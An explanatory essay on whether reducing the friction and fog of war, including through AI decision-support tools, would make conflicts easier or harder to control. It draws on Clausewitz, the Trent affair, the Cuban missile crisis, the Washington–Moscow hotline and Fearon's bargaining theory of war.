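# Would removing friction and fog from command make conflict easier or harder to control?

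## What friction, fog and a controllable conflict are

Friction and fog are soldiers' terms for two lasting conditions of war. Friction is everything that makes military action slower, harder and less reliable than planned, such as fatigue, breakdowns, lost messages and misunderstood orders. Fog is uncertainty about one's own forces and the enemy's forces and intentions. Both ideas go back to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer whose widow published his unfinished book *On War*. Armies have tried to reduce both ever since, lately with AI software that finds targets, sorts reports and drafts plans.

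Theorists disagree about whether removing friction and fog would make conflicts easier to control. Some hold that delay and doubt restrain war, because leaders who must wait have time to notice a mistake, and leaders who are unsure of winning have a reason to hold back. Clausewitz counted imperfect knowledge among the causes of the pauses in real wars. Others hold that wars start when governments misjudge each other out of ignorance, and that friction then prolongs them. Both camps can accept that a government has time to reconsider an attack if its army needs six hours to prepare, and that soldiers will go on killing after their leaders agree to a ceasefire if the order takes just as long to reach them. Historians cannot test either view directly, because no army has ever fought without friction or fog. They can only study partial reductions, which often favoured one side.

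### Friction and fog

The earliest known use of "friction" in this sense comes from a letter that Clausewitz wrote to his future wife in September 1806. According to Barry Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. This friction arose within Clausewitz's own side, before the main battles at Jena and Auerstedt, where Napoleon's forces destroyed the Prussian army less than three weeks after the letter.

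Clausewitz later widened the idea. In *On War* he wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," and explained this with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before night. The next post station has no horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to reach even a miserable lodging. None of these troubles is serious alone. An army has many more of them, because any one of its members can cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make them all less dependable. Rain can turn a three-hour march into one of eight hours and make a battalion miss the battle.

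Clausewitz wrote that commanders plan in a twilight that, like fog or moonshine, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. He also wrote that uncertainty clouds three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends. Olivia Garard's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023) stresses that this includes a commander's own force as well as the enemy's. *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse*, an article in The Bulwark, points out that the phrase "fog of war" is not Clausewitz's, in German or in English. A British colonel, Lonsdale Hale, seems to have given the phrase its first military definition in 1896.

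Clausewitz treated fog and friction together, grouping danger, exertion, information and friction in the narrow sense under the heading "general friction". American officers still speak of "fog and friction" as a pair. The difference matters for control because a force can see well and still act slowly, or act fast on bad information.

The Gulf War of 1991 comes close to the first case. Two prototype American radar aircraft, called JSTARS, tracked vehicles across large areas of desert and gave ground commanders a view that almost none before them had had. Yet by the fourth day of the ground offensive, key officers had barely slept. VII Corps, an American armoured formation, failed to take a road junction that the theatre commander wanted, and it halted at 1:30 in the morning although the offensive officially ran until eight. The example is imperfect because headquarters had also begun to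 lose track of some of their own units. For the opposite case, Zach Hughes's *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020) cites the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which in 2003 reacted very quickly to a threat that did not exist and fired on friendly forces.

### One turn of the command cycle

Military writers usually describe command as a loop. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, divided it into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Dividing it into six steps (sense, interpret, decide, transmit, act and assess) makes it easier to see where delay and doubt enter. Suppose a headquarters suspects that an enemy armoured brigade is moving towards a river crossing.

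It must first sense the brigade. Patrols have to report back, satellites pass only at certain hours, and the enemy uses camouflage and decoys. AI tools replace some of the analysts who search images and radar tracks for vehicles. The tools search much faster but make mistakes that an analyst would not. Hughes describes how engineers put a few dabs of paint on a small toy turtle and led an image classifier to label it a rifle repeatedly. An enemy could use such tricks to hide a tank or make a harmless vehicle look like a target.

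Then someone has to interpret the sighting. The brigade may be attacking, exercising or bluffing, and the commander's staff must reconcile contradictory reports. Decision-support systems have long been used mainly for this. They gather and fuse information and propose assessments, targets or courses of action, but formally leave the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. NATO's Maven Smart System, which became fully operational in August 2026 according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), is one of these systems.

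Fusing reports into one map is easier than working out intentions, which radar can't detect, and the software is weakest where reports are sparse or contradictory. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested large language models on 136 military scenarios, and in some trials the testers hid parts of the tactical picture. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, fell only a little at first; Claude Opus 4.6 started at 0.84 and lost few points. As the testers hid more, the scores collapsed. High levels of contradictory intelligence had the same effect on every model, whatever its size. As the evidence got worse, the models relied on the simplest numbers still available and confidently recommended action instead of becoming more cautious. The test used models from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores matter less than the pattern, which developers of newer systems would need to rule out.

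The commander decides by comparing courses of action that the staff has drafted, such as holding the crossing, destroying the bridge or striking the column on the road. Drafting takes hours or days, and each draft rests on a guess about the enemy's reply. AI has begun to do this work too. *The Machine Staff*, by Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington (2026), describes a system that was used to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. Research on fitting such tools into an army's formal planning procedure remains limited, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). The danger at this step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, by Amber Brittain-Hale and Pieter Soldaat (2026), adds a slower danger. Commanders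 learn to read a situation by practice, so officers who defer to software may never acquire the skill they would need to catch its errors. And if every headquarters uses the same models, nobody is left who sees the situation differently.

The order must then reach the units, and they must understand it. Tired people mishear orders. In the last days of the 1991 offensive, Rupert Smith, who commanded the British armoured division, began issuing his orders in writing because neither senders nor receivers could trust their memories. Digital networks have probably done more than AI to shorten this step, but they have also made forces dependent on the network.

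Friction in Clausewitz's plainest sense remains when forces act. Tanks need fuel, crews need sleep, bridges have weight limits and roads turn to mud, whatever software commanders use. Uncrewed weapons remove the crew's fatigue but not the other limits.

Last, the headquarters has to assess what it has achieved. In mid-1993, Western officials were still arguing about whether the fighting in 1991 had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best armoured force, to stop it from threatening its neighbours. They learned that it had not in October 1994, when Guard units with tanks that had escaped destruction moved against Kuwait again. Software can compare images from before and after a strike in minutes, but no image taken in 1991 could have shown what Saddam Hussein would decide to do three years later.

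AI therefore speeds up the cycle unevenly. It saves the most time in searching, sorting and drafting, and the least in moving heavy loads over ground. Most of the time it saves comes from steps in which a commander or a government would be weighing doubts.

### Whether technology can lift the fog

American officers expected far more than this in the 1990s. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed linking sensors, command networks and precision weapons, most of which already existed. *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996) presented the result as a qualitative jump in the effective use of force. Within a cube of space some 200 nautical miles on a side, American forces would detect, track and classify most or all militarily important objects on land, at sea and in the air. Owens concluded that technology could lift the fog of war for American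 commanders, and he later wrote that it challenged "all the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war".

Watts, a retired air force officer who had worked on the official study of air power in the Gulf War, replied that friction has sources no network can remove. One is the limits of the human body and mind. A historian of the American Civil War found that Confederate soldiers could stand almost anything for four days and cracked on the fifth, and the American command in 1991 faltered at about the same point. Another is the way information is scattered. Some of it is in people's heads and cannot be entered in a database, such as a pilot's sense of how a wingman will react to a surprise. Some of it, like the fate of the Republican Guard, does not exist until later.

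His remaining argument concerns the enemy's reactions. Watts drew on a very simple mathematical model of a battle built by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa. When reinforcements depended on how the battle was going, the results became chaotic. Tiny changes in the starting numbers could alter the outcome, and greater strength did not always bring a better result. When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the chaos generally disappeared. They warned against assuming that real battles work the same way. Watts accepted that the model was crude but took it as a sign that prediction fails wherever two sides keep responding to each other, however much either of them knows.

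Owens and Watts were partly arguing about different things. Owens made a claim about locating objects within a bounded area. Watts counted eight sources of friction, including political limits on force and the mismatch between a war's ends and its means, so he also counted the troubles of the American occupation of Iraq after May 2003 as friction. No sensor could have removed those troubles, and a critic may fairly object that such a broad concept is hard to prove wrong. Watts knew of this objection and shortened his list to human limits, uncertain information and unpredictable interaction.

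Watts has the stronger argument on the practical question. Herbert McMaster, then an army officer, reached a similar conclusion as American forces were taking Baghdad. In *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster (2003) called the belief that information technology would lift the fog an unfounded basis for planning an army. AI does weaken one part of Watts's argument. He wrote that friction would persist as long as human frailties remained an integral part of war, but software that reads reports does not get tired. His points about scattered information and a reacting enemy apply to machines as much as to people.

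Watts also predicted that technology which reduced friction in some areas would see it "balloon in others". Nikolas Gardner (2024) builds on this in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, arguing that new sensors, networks, autonomous systems and computers appear to reduce some aspects of friction while they amplify others and may introduce new ones. According to Hughes, this happens because armed forces cut the crew or add to the task when a tool makes a job easier. Bombers that once needed nearly a dozen people now fly with two, who have more to attend to. Michael Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, writes that AI gives a headquarters better awareness and speed, but also fabricated outputs, misclassified objects and reasoning that nobody can inspect. The Australian Army Research Centre, summarising a 2021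 article on autonomous weapons, notes that the simplest safeguard is to keep a person in charge of the weapon, but that this slows it down, which matters most against an enemy that also has AI.

Nobody can say whether the new friction outweighs the old, because, as Watts admitted, there is no common unit for measuring friction. Its source has changed, though. Mistakes that once came from a tired officer who misread a map, and whom a colleague could question, now come from a program that misclassifies a vehicle, and a whole alliance may share that program.

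### The three parts of control

Owens and Watts cared about winning, and having less friction than the enemy is enough for that. *Joint Vision 2020*, an American planning document, accordingly set the goal of a "frictional imbalance". Control is a different goal, because an army can keep winning battles in a war that its government can neither limit nor end. A conflict is controllable if its leaders can avoid a war they do not want, keep a war within chosen limits, and stop it when they decide to.

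Avoiding an unwanted war depends heavily on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. A government that wants peace may still attack if it believes its missiles will soon be destroyed.

Keeping a war limited means preventing escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. One side can therefore escalate without knowing it. An attacker may regard a raid on an air base as just another raid, but the defender will see it as an escalation if it keeps nuclear-armed aircraft there, and the attacker may not know about them.

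To stop a war, two leaders have to decide to end it, their orders have to reach every unit, the units have to obey, and each side needs some way of seeing that the other has stopped.

The same improvement can help with one of these tasks and harm another. In a crisis, a radar network that can track mobile missile launchers may calm a government that feared an attack by showing that the launchers have not left their garrisons. But it also supplies their coordinates, which makes a first strike more tempting and gives the launchers' owner, who knows this, a new reason to fire before losing them. If war comes anyway, the same radar can later confirm that the launchers have pulled back under a ceasefire. Much depends on who has the radar, since a launcher crew that feels watched will behave differently from one that believes it is hidden.

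## How delay and doubt hold a conflict back

The argument that friction and fog restrain war begins with Clausewitz's question of why two armies at war ever stop before one of them has won. Most campaigns before his day had consisted largely of standing still, and in some older wars over minor interests the troops had been idle for nine-tenths of their time under arms. He explains these pauses in the first chapter of *On War* and in a short chapter of its third book.

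### Why armies pause

Clausewitz did not count the time an action needs as a pause, even when a general works slowly. He found only one good reason for a commander to wait longer than that, which was the hope of a better moment later. But a moment that is better for one side is worse for the other, so they cannot both gain by waiting. If one army will be stronger in four weeks, its enemy does best to strike before then. So if both commanders know the whole situation, one of them always has a reason to act, and the fighting should never stop.

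Clausewitz argued that equal strength does not explain a pause in fighting. One side must want something it does not yet have, such as a province, or there would be no war, and that side has to act to get it. If it is too weak to act and expects no change, the two sides must make peace. In his argument, full knowledge therefore leads either to continuous fighting or to a settlement. Readers who take him to say that it always means more violence overlook the second possibility.

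Continuous fighting would drive a war towards its extremes. Passions would rise with no time to cool. Each action would follow directly from the one before, making it more important and more dangerous. Real wars rarely look like this, so something must slow them down, and Clausewitz named three causes.

Timidity is one cause of delay. People dread danger and responsibility, so an army stands still unless a strong will or pressure from above keeps pushing it. Imperfect knowledge is another cause. A commander who has to guess at the enemy's position may believe that the enemy holds the initiative when he holds it himself. Both commanders may then think it wise to wait, although waiting helps only one of them.

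The remaining counterweight is the strength of defence, which Clausewitz explained with arithmetic. Suppose two armies are equal and defending adds *b* to an army's strength. An army that defends is ahead by *b*. If it attacks instead, its opponent has the advantage and it is behind by *b*, so changing from defence to attack leaves it 2*b* worse off relative to its opponent. Army A can therefore be too weak to attack B while B is too weak to attack A, and both can know it. So one side's reason to wait is not always a reason for the other to attack. If A would rather fight in four weeks than today, B would like A to attack today, but B does not necessarily gain by attacking A.

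Clausewitz thought that the strength of defence explained most pauses in fighting, and that weak motives explained the very long ones. He ranked fog below both as a cause. Removing fog would therefore leave many pauses in place as long as defence keeps its advantage, but defence loses part of that advantage when an enemy can find the defending forces.

He also thought that pauses changed the character of a war. They spread the action over time, dull the sense of danger and let a side recover its balance. The slower a war moves, the more easily a general can repair an error, so he can act on probabilities and commit less than everything he has. Because a real war is not fought in a single blow, it lasts long enough for a government to keep directing it. Pauses therefore matter for control, since a government can limit or end a war only if it still has time to direct it.

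Two of Clausewitz's own remarks make this less reassuring. He wrote that the chance to repair errors makes a general bolder, and a government that counts on having time to correct a mistake may likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid. He also knew that pauses depend on both sides. The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon had been fought almost without pause, and he warned that a cabinet with slow habits would suffer badly against an enemy who did not share them. A state that keeps friction as a safeguard while its opponent gets rid of it risks losing.

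Errors also do more damage at some times than at others. Clausewitz distinguished periods of rest, when neither side is trying to change anything, from periods of tension, when one side has begun to move and the other to resist. A single false march can decide a campaign during tension, while only a glaring error provokes a reaction during rest. Leaders therefore most need time to correct mistakes in a crisis, when they usually have the least.

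### Two commanders who both wait

A small example shows how ignorance can produce a pause. Suppose an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's numbers to win. General North has 16,000 men and General South has 10,000, with 4,000 more due in three weeks. North could win today, because his advantage is 1.6 to one. In three weeks it will be about 1.1 to one, which is too small to win.

Now suppose each general overrates the other by 40 per cent. North thinks he faces 14,000 men, decides he has too few to attack, and waits. South thinks he faces more than 22,000 and digs in. After three weeks the reinforcements arrive, and North could no longer win even if he learned the truth. The two governments have had those three weeks to talk. South would have waited in any case, so only North's error prevented an attack. Overrating an enemy restrains a war when the side making the error could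 otherwise have attacked profitably.

Accurate sensing removes that error. Satellites and drones, and software that counts the vehicles in their images, show North 10,000 men at the river and 4,000 on the road. He now has a good reason to attack and a deadline. If South can see just as well, he knows what is coming and must retreat, fight at a disadvantage or give North what he wants. In this example, neither has a reason to wait.

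The result depends on the numbers, though, as three versions of the same meeting show.

| Real strengths | North's estimate of South | What North does in fog | What North does with accurate sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 10,000 | 14,000 | Waits | Attacks and wins |
| 13,000 against 10,000 | 14,000 | Waits | Waits, because defence is strong enough |
| 13,000 against 10,000 | 8,000 | Attacks and fails | Waits |

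Better information starts a battle in the top row, changes nothing in the middle row and prevents a battle in the bottom row. Clausewitz conceded that poor knowledge causes untimely action as easily as untimely inaction, and that by itself it would no more slow a war than speed it up. To conclude that fog delays war on balance, he also had to assume that people are much more inclined to overestimate an opponent's power than to underestimate it.

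### Whether people overrate their enemies

He gave no evidence for this beyond an appeal to human nature, but the American Civil War offers a good example. In April 1862 a Union army under George McClellan reached Yorktown in Virginia, where some 13,000 Confederates marched back and forth to look like a much larger force. McClellan had several times their number, but he spent a month on a siege, and Confederate reinforcements arrived while he prepared it. He made almost exactly North's mistake. The episode also shows that a pause need not make a war easier to control. A quick Union success that spring might have ended the war, which instead went on for three more years.

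Prussia in 1806 is an example against him. Its government sent Napoleon an ultimatum before its Russian ally could bring an army into the field, so Prussia fought at Jena and Auerstedt without Russian help. Experiments also count against him. In a wargame study that the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, volunteers expected to do better than they did, and the most overconfident were the most likely to attack. Volunteers in a laboratory differ from a cabinet or a general staff, so the study is better evidence that the opposite bias exists than of how often it governs real decisions.

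The historical record is also a biased sample. Governments that underrate an enemy are more likely to go to war than those that overrate it, so histories of how wars began will be full of overconfidence even if overestimates are just as common. The two kinds of evidence may also concern different people. Clausewitz was writing about commanders in wars already under way, who have good reason to inflate the enemy's numbers because they would be blamed for a defeat. The premise that leaders overrate the enemy is more believable for them than for a government deciding whether to start a war.

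His argument does not need commanders to exaggerate the enemy's strength, however, if it relies partly on his other counterweight, timidity. Suppose that North has 16,000 men and knows only that South has either 7,000 or 13,000, with equal chances. His estimate is correct on average, at 10,000, and an attack on 10,000 men would succeed. But an attack now has an even chance of failing, and a general who could lose his army will probably want better odds, so doubt alone holds him back. This version assumes only that commanders fear a defeat more than they value a victory of the same size, which seems safer than assuming that they habitually exaggerate.

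This is also the version that decision-support software threatens most directly. A staff that receives one confident estimate loses sight of the range behind it. Software does not dread responsibility either, and in the WARBENCH trials language models kept confidently recommending action as testers removed their evidence. A tool that showed North both possible numbers would leave his caution intact, but one that reported only the average, 10,000, would remove his reason to hesitate even though the uncertainty remained.

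### The Trent affair

Diplomatic crises test a different part of the argument, the value of time. On 8 November 1861, seven months into the American Civil War, the Union naval captain Charles Wilkes stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* off Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys, James Mason and John Slidell, who were travelling to seek recognition in London and Paris. Wilkes acted without orders, and he broke the law of the sea by taking passengers from a neutral ship without bringing it before a court.

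No working telegraph crossed the Atlantic during the Trent Affair. A cable had opened in August 1858 but failed on 1 September after carrying only 400 messages, according to Henry Field's *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*. News again went by steamer, and Donald Rakestraw's *The Trent Affair* calls the resulting delay critical to preventing a conflict.

London learned of the seizure on 25 November, more than two weeks after it happened. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, met his cabinet in a fury on 28 November, and by 30 November his ministers had drafted their demands. The Queen's husband, Prince Albert, thought the wording too harsh for President Lincoln to accept. He added the hope that Wilkes had acted on his own or misunderstood his orders, which gave the Americans a way to retreat without humiliation. The revised dispatch left on 1 December and passed ships carrying reports that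 Americans were delighted with Wilkes. Those reports began to appear in the London press on 4 December. If a cable had brought them a week earlier, Albert would have had a harder time making the case for softer wording.

Anger thus peaked at different times on the two sides of the ocean. The North had celebrated in mid-November. By the time Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, raised the demands informally on 19 December, Americans had had a month to think about fighting Britain and the Confederacy together. The dispute had also begun to cost them money, as American government bonds fell and British investment firms halted business in the United States, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair*. In Britain, Albert's death on 14 December had pushed the quarrel out of the newspapers, and ministers were discovering how poorly defended Canada was,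 with some of its military installations turned into reformatories and asylums.

Both governments then added their own delays. Private letters from London let Lyons sound out Secretary of State William Seward before delivering anything official. Seward asked for more time, so the seven days allowed for an answer began only on 23 December. Lincoln's cabinet met on Christmas Day and agreed on 26 December to release the envoys, 48 days after Wilkes seized them.

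Field drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He wrote that a single word of explanation could have prevented the quarrel, and he quoted *The Times* of London as saying that the two countries had nearly gone to war for lack of a telegraph. Field's brother Cyrus was the cable's chief promoter, which gave Field a reason to make this argument, but the argument has some merit. Seward's assurance that Wilkes had acted without authority did not reach the American legation in London until 17 December. By then the British government had spent almost three weeks preparing for war without that assurance, and had begun sending more than 11,000 troops to Canada. But the first news over a working cable would probably not have been an explanation. Lincoln's administration was still praising Wilkes in November and had not yet decided to give up the envoys.

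How near the two countries came to war is in dispute. Niels Eichhorn, writing in the Journal of the Civil War Era's *Lessons in Diplomacy* (2017), argues that historians have mistaken Palmerston for the belligerent man he had been before the Crimean War of the 1850s. In his account, that war's failures had made Palmerston cautious, and the troops went to Canada to defend it against an American attack. If Eichhorn is right, delay gave a reluctant government time to find a way out, rather than holding back one that was bent on war. Delay would then have mattered less, but it still helped, because Palmerston had publicly committed himself to demands that the Americans might have refused in their first enthusiasm.

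### The telegraph and the pace of diplomacy

After a working telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, governments had to get used to crises without weeks of delay between messages. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, studied the change through three cases: the Anglo-American crisis of 1812, the *Trent* affair, and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He concluded that a faster pace encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly.

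Donald Steury (2004), a CIA historian, describes the mechanism in his review of the book. Before the telegraph, ambassadors were out of reach of instructions and had wide freedom to settle a quarrel, usually before the public had formed an opinion of it. Once messages took less than a day, foreign ministries took control, and governments decided questions of peace and war while feelings were at their height. Diplomats later saw the weeks once lost to delay as time in which tempers had cooled.

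Slow communication can also contribute to a war, as it may have in 1812. Two days before the United States declared war, British ministers announced that they would suspend the trade restrictions that were one of the main American grievances, but the news was still at sea when the war began. A telegraph might have prevented the war, and it would have spared the men who died at New Orleans after the peace treaty had been signed.

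Steury doubts that speed explains the most important crisis of the telegraph age. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum. Steury puts more blame on Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, whose fear of a catastrophic war kept Britain from taking a clear position when one might have helped. An American vice-consul in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent Washington a warning of war by letter on 13 July, and it arrived on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war. He had reason to economize, since Seward's first coded telegram to France, in 1866, had cost three times Seward's annual salary.

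This objection covers only the first part of the crisis. Delay helps only leaders who use it to look for a way out, and governments left the slow weeks of July almost unused. The Austrian ultimatum then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply, and governments had to negotiate hurriedly by telegraph while their armies mobilised. Within two weeks of the ultimatum, five great powers were at war.

### Thirteen days in 1962

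During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had time to deliberate and used it. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in western Cuba. The flight almost did not happen, because on 10 September officials had decided to avoid flying over that part of the island. Alexander George stresses in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that the photographs came before the missiles were ready to fire, so the president could deliberate at some length. Kennedy said afterwards that if he had had to act within the first 24 hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

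Better sensing created this time. The U-2 found the missiles before they were ready, which lengthened the decision window, the time left for a leader to decide after a threat has been detected and assessed and before an order must go out. If the American government had discovered the missiles only when they were ready, it would have had more fog and less room for delay.

At first most of the advisers favoured bombing. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled a general feeling that an air strike could be the only course, and passing his brother a note in which he compared himself to Tojo, the Japanese prime minister, planning Pearl Harbor. His memoir is a poor guide to his own part, and an article on the History News Network calls the familiar picture of him as a dove from the start extremely misleading. It is better established that most of the others began by favouring an air strike,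 and that the president announced a naval blockade on 22 October.

The advisers argued about whether time was on their side. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was not, because more missiles would become ready each day and the Soviets could hide the launch sites. Clausewitz reasoned in the same way that a side should act now if the present is its better moment, which meant the United States should have struck at once. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, answered that a strike would miss some of the sites anyway and leave the country open to a counterattack. It would also kill thousands of Soviet soldiers, and Moscow would probably retaliate somewhere, perhaps outside Cuba. The advisers also discussed starting with a blockade and bombing later, which would give them still more time.

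McNamara's case against an air strike rested on doubt. He could not be sure of destroying every missile or of where the Soviets would reply, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. The Americans were cautious even though they underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba. It had about 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and Kennedy's advisers did not know that it had nuclear warheads for its short-range weapons. Knowing about those warheads would have given them the best argument against an invasion. Without that knowledge, an invasion looked safer than it was.

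Time alone did not decide the outcome. According to a U.S. Institute of Peace study, the crisis is evidence of the limits of presidential power and could have ended very differently under another president. Kennedy also deliberated for most of a week before the public knew anything, so he escaped the pressure that Nickles found in crises of the telegraph age.

Delay did harm once the two leaders had to deal with each other. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had decided by 25 October to remove at least some of the missiles, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. His letter reached the American embassy in Moscow at 5 p.m. on 26 October and the White House about eleven hours later, at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. By then the Americans had spent more than a day preparing to attack an opponent who had already decided to give way.

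The next day Khrushchev sent a second message, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two expressed Khrushchev's real position. That same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. When Khrushchev accepted a settlement on 28 October, he had his answer read out on Moscow radio because the diplomatic channel was too slow.

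### The hotline

Eight months later the two governments dealt with the part of the delay that had nearly hurt them. On 20 June 1963 their representatives in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct communications link for emergencies. Each government agreed to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The link was meant to reduce the risk of a nuclear exchange through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack, according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. American officials wanted to reserve it for crises that moved too fast for normal consultation, according to *Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists.

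The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone seen in films. Text has an advantage over speech in a crisis, since staff at the receiving end can translate it carefully and a leader can read it twice before answering. The link used punched paper tape to encrypt messages, and a Norwegian company made the encryption equipment for both ends, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2024). The first circuits ran by transatlantic cable and radio, and the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971. They agreed on further improvements in 1984 and 1988, according to a commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding*.

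The hotline sped up only the communication between the two leaders. It had no connection to radars, bombers or missile crews, and neither government gave up any step in its procedure for ordering an attack. In October 1962 it could have cut the eleven hours that Khrushchev's letter took to perhaps one, without shortening the days in which Kennedy's advisers argued. The hotline made war less likely because it removed friction between two governments trying to understand each other, which had added danger in 1962, but kept the friction between an alarm and an irreversible act, which had helped.

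The hotline still works only if leaders have time to use it. Somebody has to write a message, translate it and decide whether to believe it. Even with a faster line, Kennedy would have had to decide which of Khrushchev's two letters to trust. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. The hotline can help prevent a launch, but a leader who already believes missiles are on the way may have no time to ask whether they are.

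## How better information can prevent a war

The hotline gave two governments a faster way to talk, but a government has little reason to believe what an enemy tells it. Many theorists think wars start because governments know too little about each other. In the best-known version of this view, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If he was right, satellites and software that show each side what the other can do should prevent wars, as accurate sensing did when General North underrated his enemy.

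The political scientist James Fearon agreed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that ignorance matters, but thought Blainey had left out the main step. He began with a simple account of when two governments should be able to settle.

### The room for a deal

Suppose that A and B both claim a province worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability p, and the war causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, measured on the same scale. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. So A should accept any share above p − cA, and B should let A have any share below p + cB. Fearon called the space between these limits the bargaining range. Because war causes losses to both sides, this range always exists, and any deal within it is better for both governments than fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they sometimes fail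 to reach such a deal.

One reason is that they may disagree about p. If A puts its own chance of winning at pA, it will insist on at least pA − cA. If B puts A's chance at pB, it will concede at most pB + cB. A deal exists only when

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of the province's value. If A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A demands at least 0.6 of the province and B offers at most 0.5, so no division is acceptable to both. If better intelligence moves the estimates to 0.6 and 0.5, A will accept as little as 0.5 and B will offer as much as 0.6. They can then avoid the war by agreeing on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6.

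The two governments still disagree in the second case, but they can settle because their combined cost of fighting is at least as large as the difference between their estimates. Intelligence therefore does not have to be perfect to prevent a war. Lowering the cost of fighting reduces how much the governments can disagree and still settle. If uncrewed weapons cut the cost to 0.04 for each side, estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 would no longer leave a deal that both prefer to war.

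Fearon assumes that leaders don't seek risk for its own sake and that they can divide what they are fighting over. A throne is hard to divide, and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should have Spain's. But governments can usually offer money or trade one issue for another to reach a deal, and Fearon considers truly indivisible disputes rare. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker that bears the losses of war, but a ruler who sends other people to fight may give those losses almost no weight.

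### Why governments misjudge each other

Blainey blamed disagreements about which side is stronger on moods. Leaders surround themselves with people who agree with them, and nationalism leads them to believe that their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. If moods are the whole explanation, more data may not help much, because a leader in such a mood can ignore it.

Fearon asked how two rational governments could disagree. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If so, disagreement between rational governments must come from private information, such as the quality of an army, a plan of attack, or how much a leader is willing to lose. Sharing this information would help both governments by revealing deals they both prefer to war, but Fearon argued that each also has a reason to lie, because it wants a good deal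 for itself.

States sometimes benefit from exaggerating their willingness to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning had little effect in Berlin.

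At other times a state gains by hiding its strength or its plans. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's government was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians saw no need to concede much to a weaker country. If war cost each side a tenth of the value of what was in dispute, Russia would have had to rate Japan's chances at 0.3 or better for any deal to be acceptable to both. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced that its army had improved, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

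A sensor avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the enemy's honesty. Russia could have learned about the Japanese army without Japan's consent, just as Japan's better intelligence service had learned a great deal about Russian forces. But a camera would not have shown everything Russia missed, much of which was the effect of ten years of reform and training. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's new ally, had a good idea of that effect.

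### Whether optimism alone can start a war

Blainey's idea, now usually called mutual optimism, has a logical problem. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, explain it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to a contest, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

Alice at first thinks a 4, 5 or 6 is good enough to play. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must also have at least a 4. A 4 can therefore never win, and Alice should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob works this out too, so nobody plays with less than a 5, and a 5 cannot win either. That leaves only the sixes, which always tie, and a tie is not worth the fee, so nobody plays, whatever their number.

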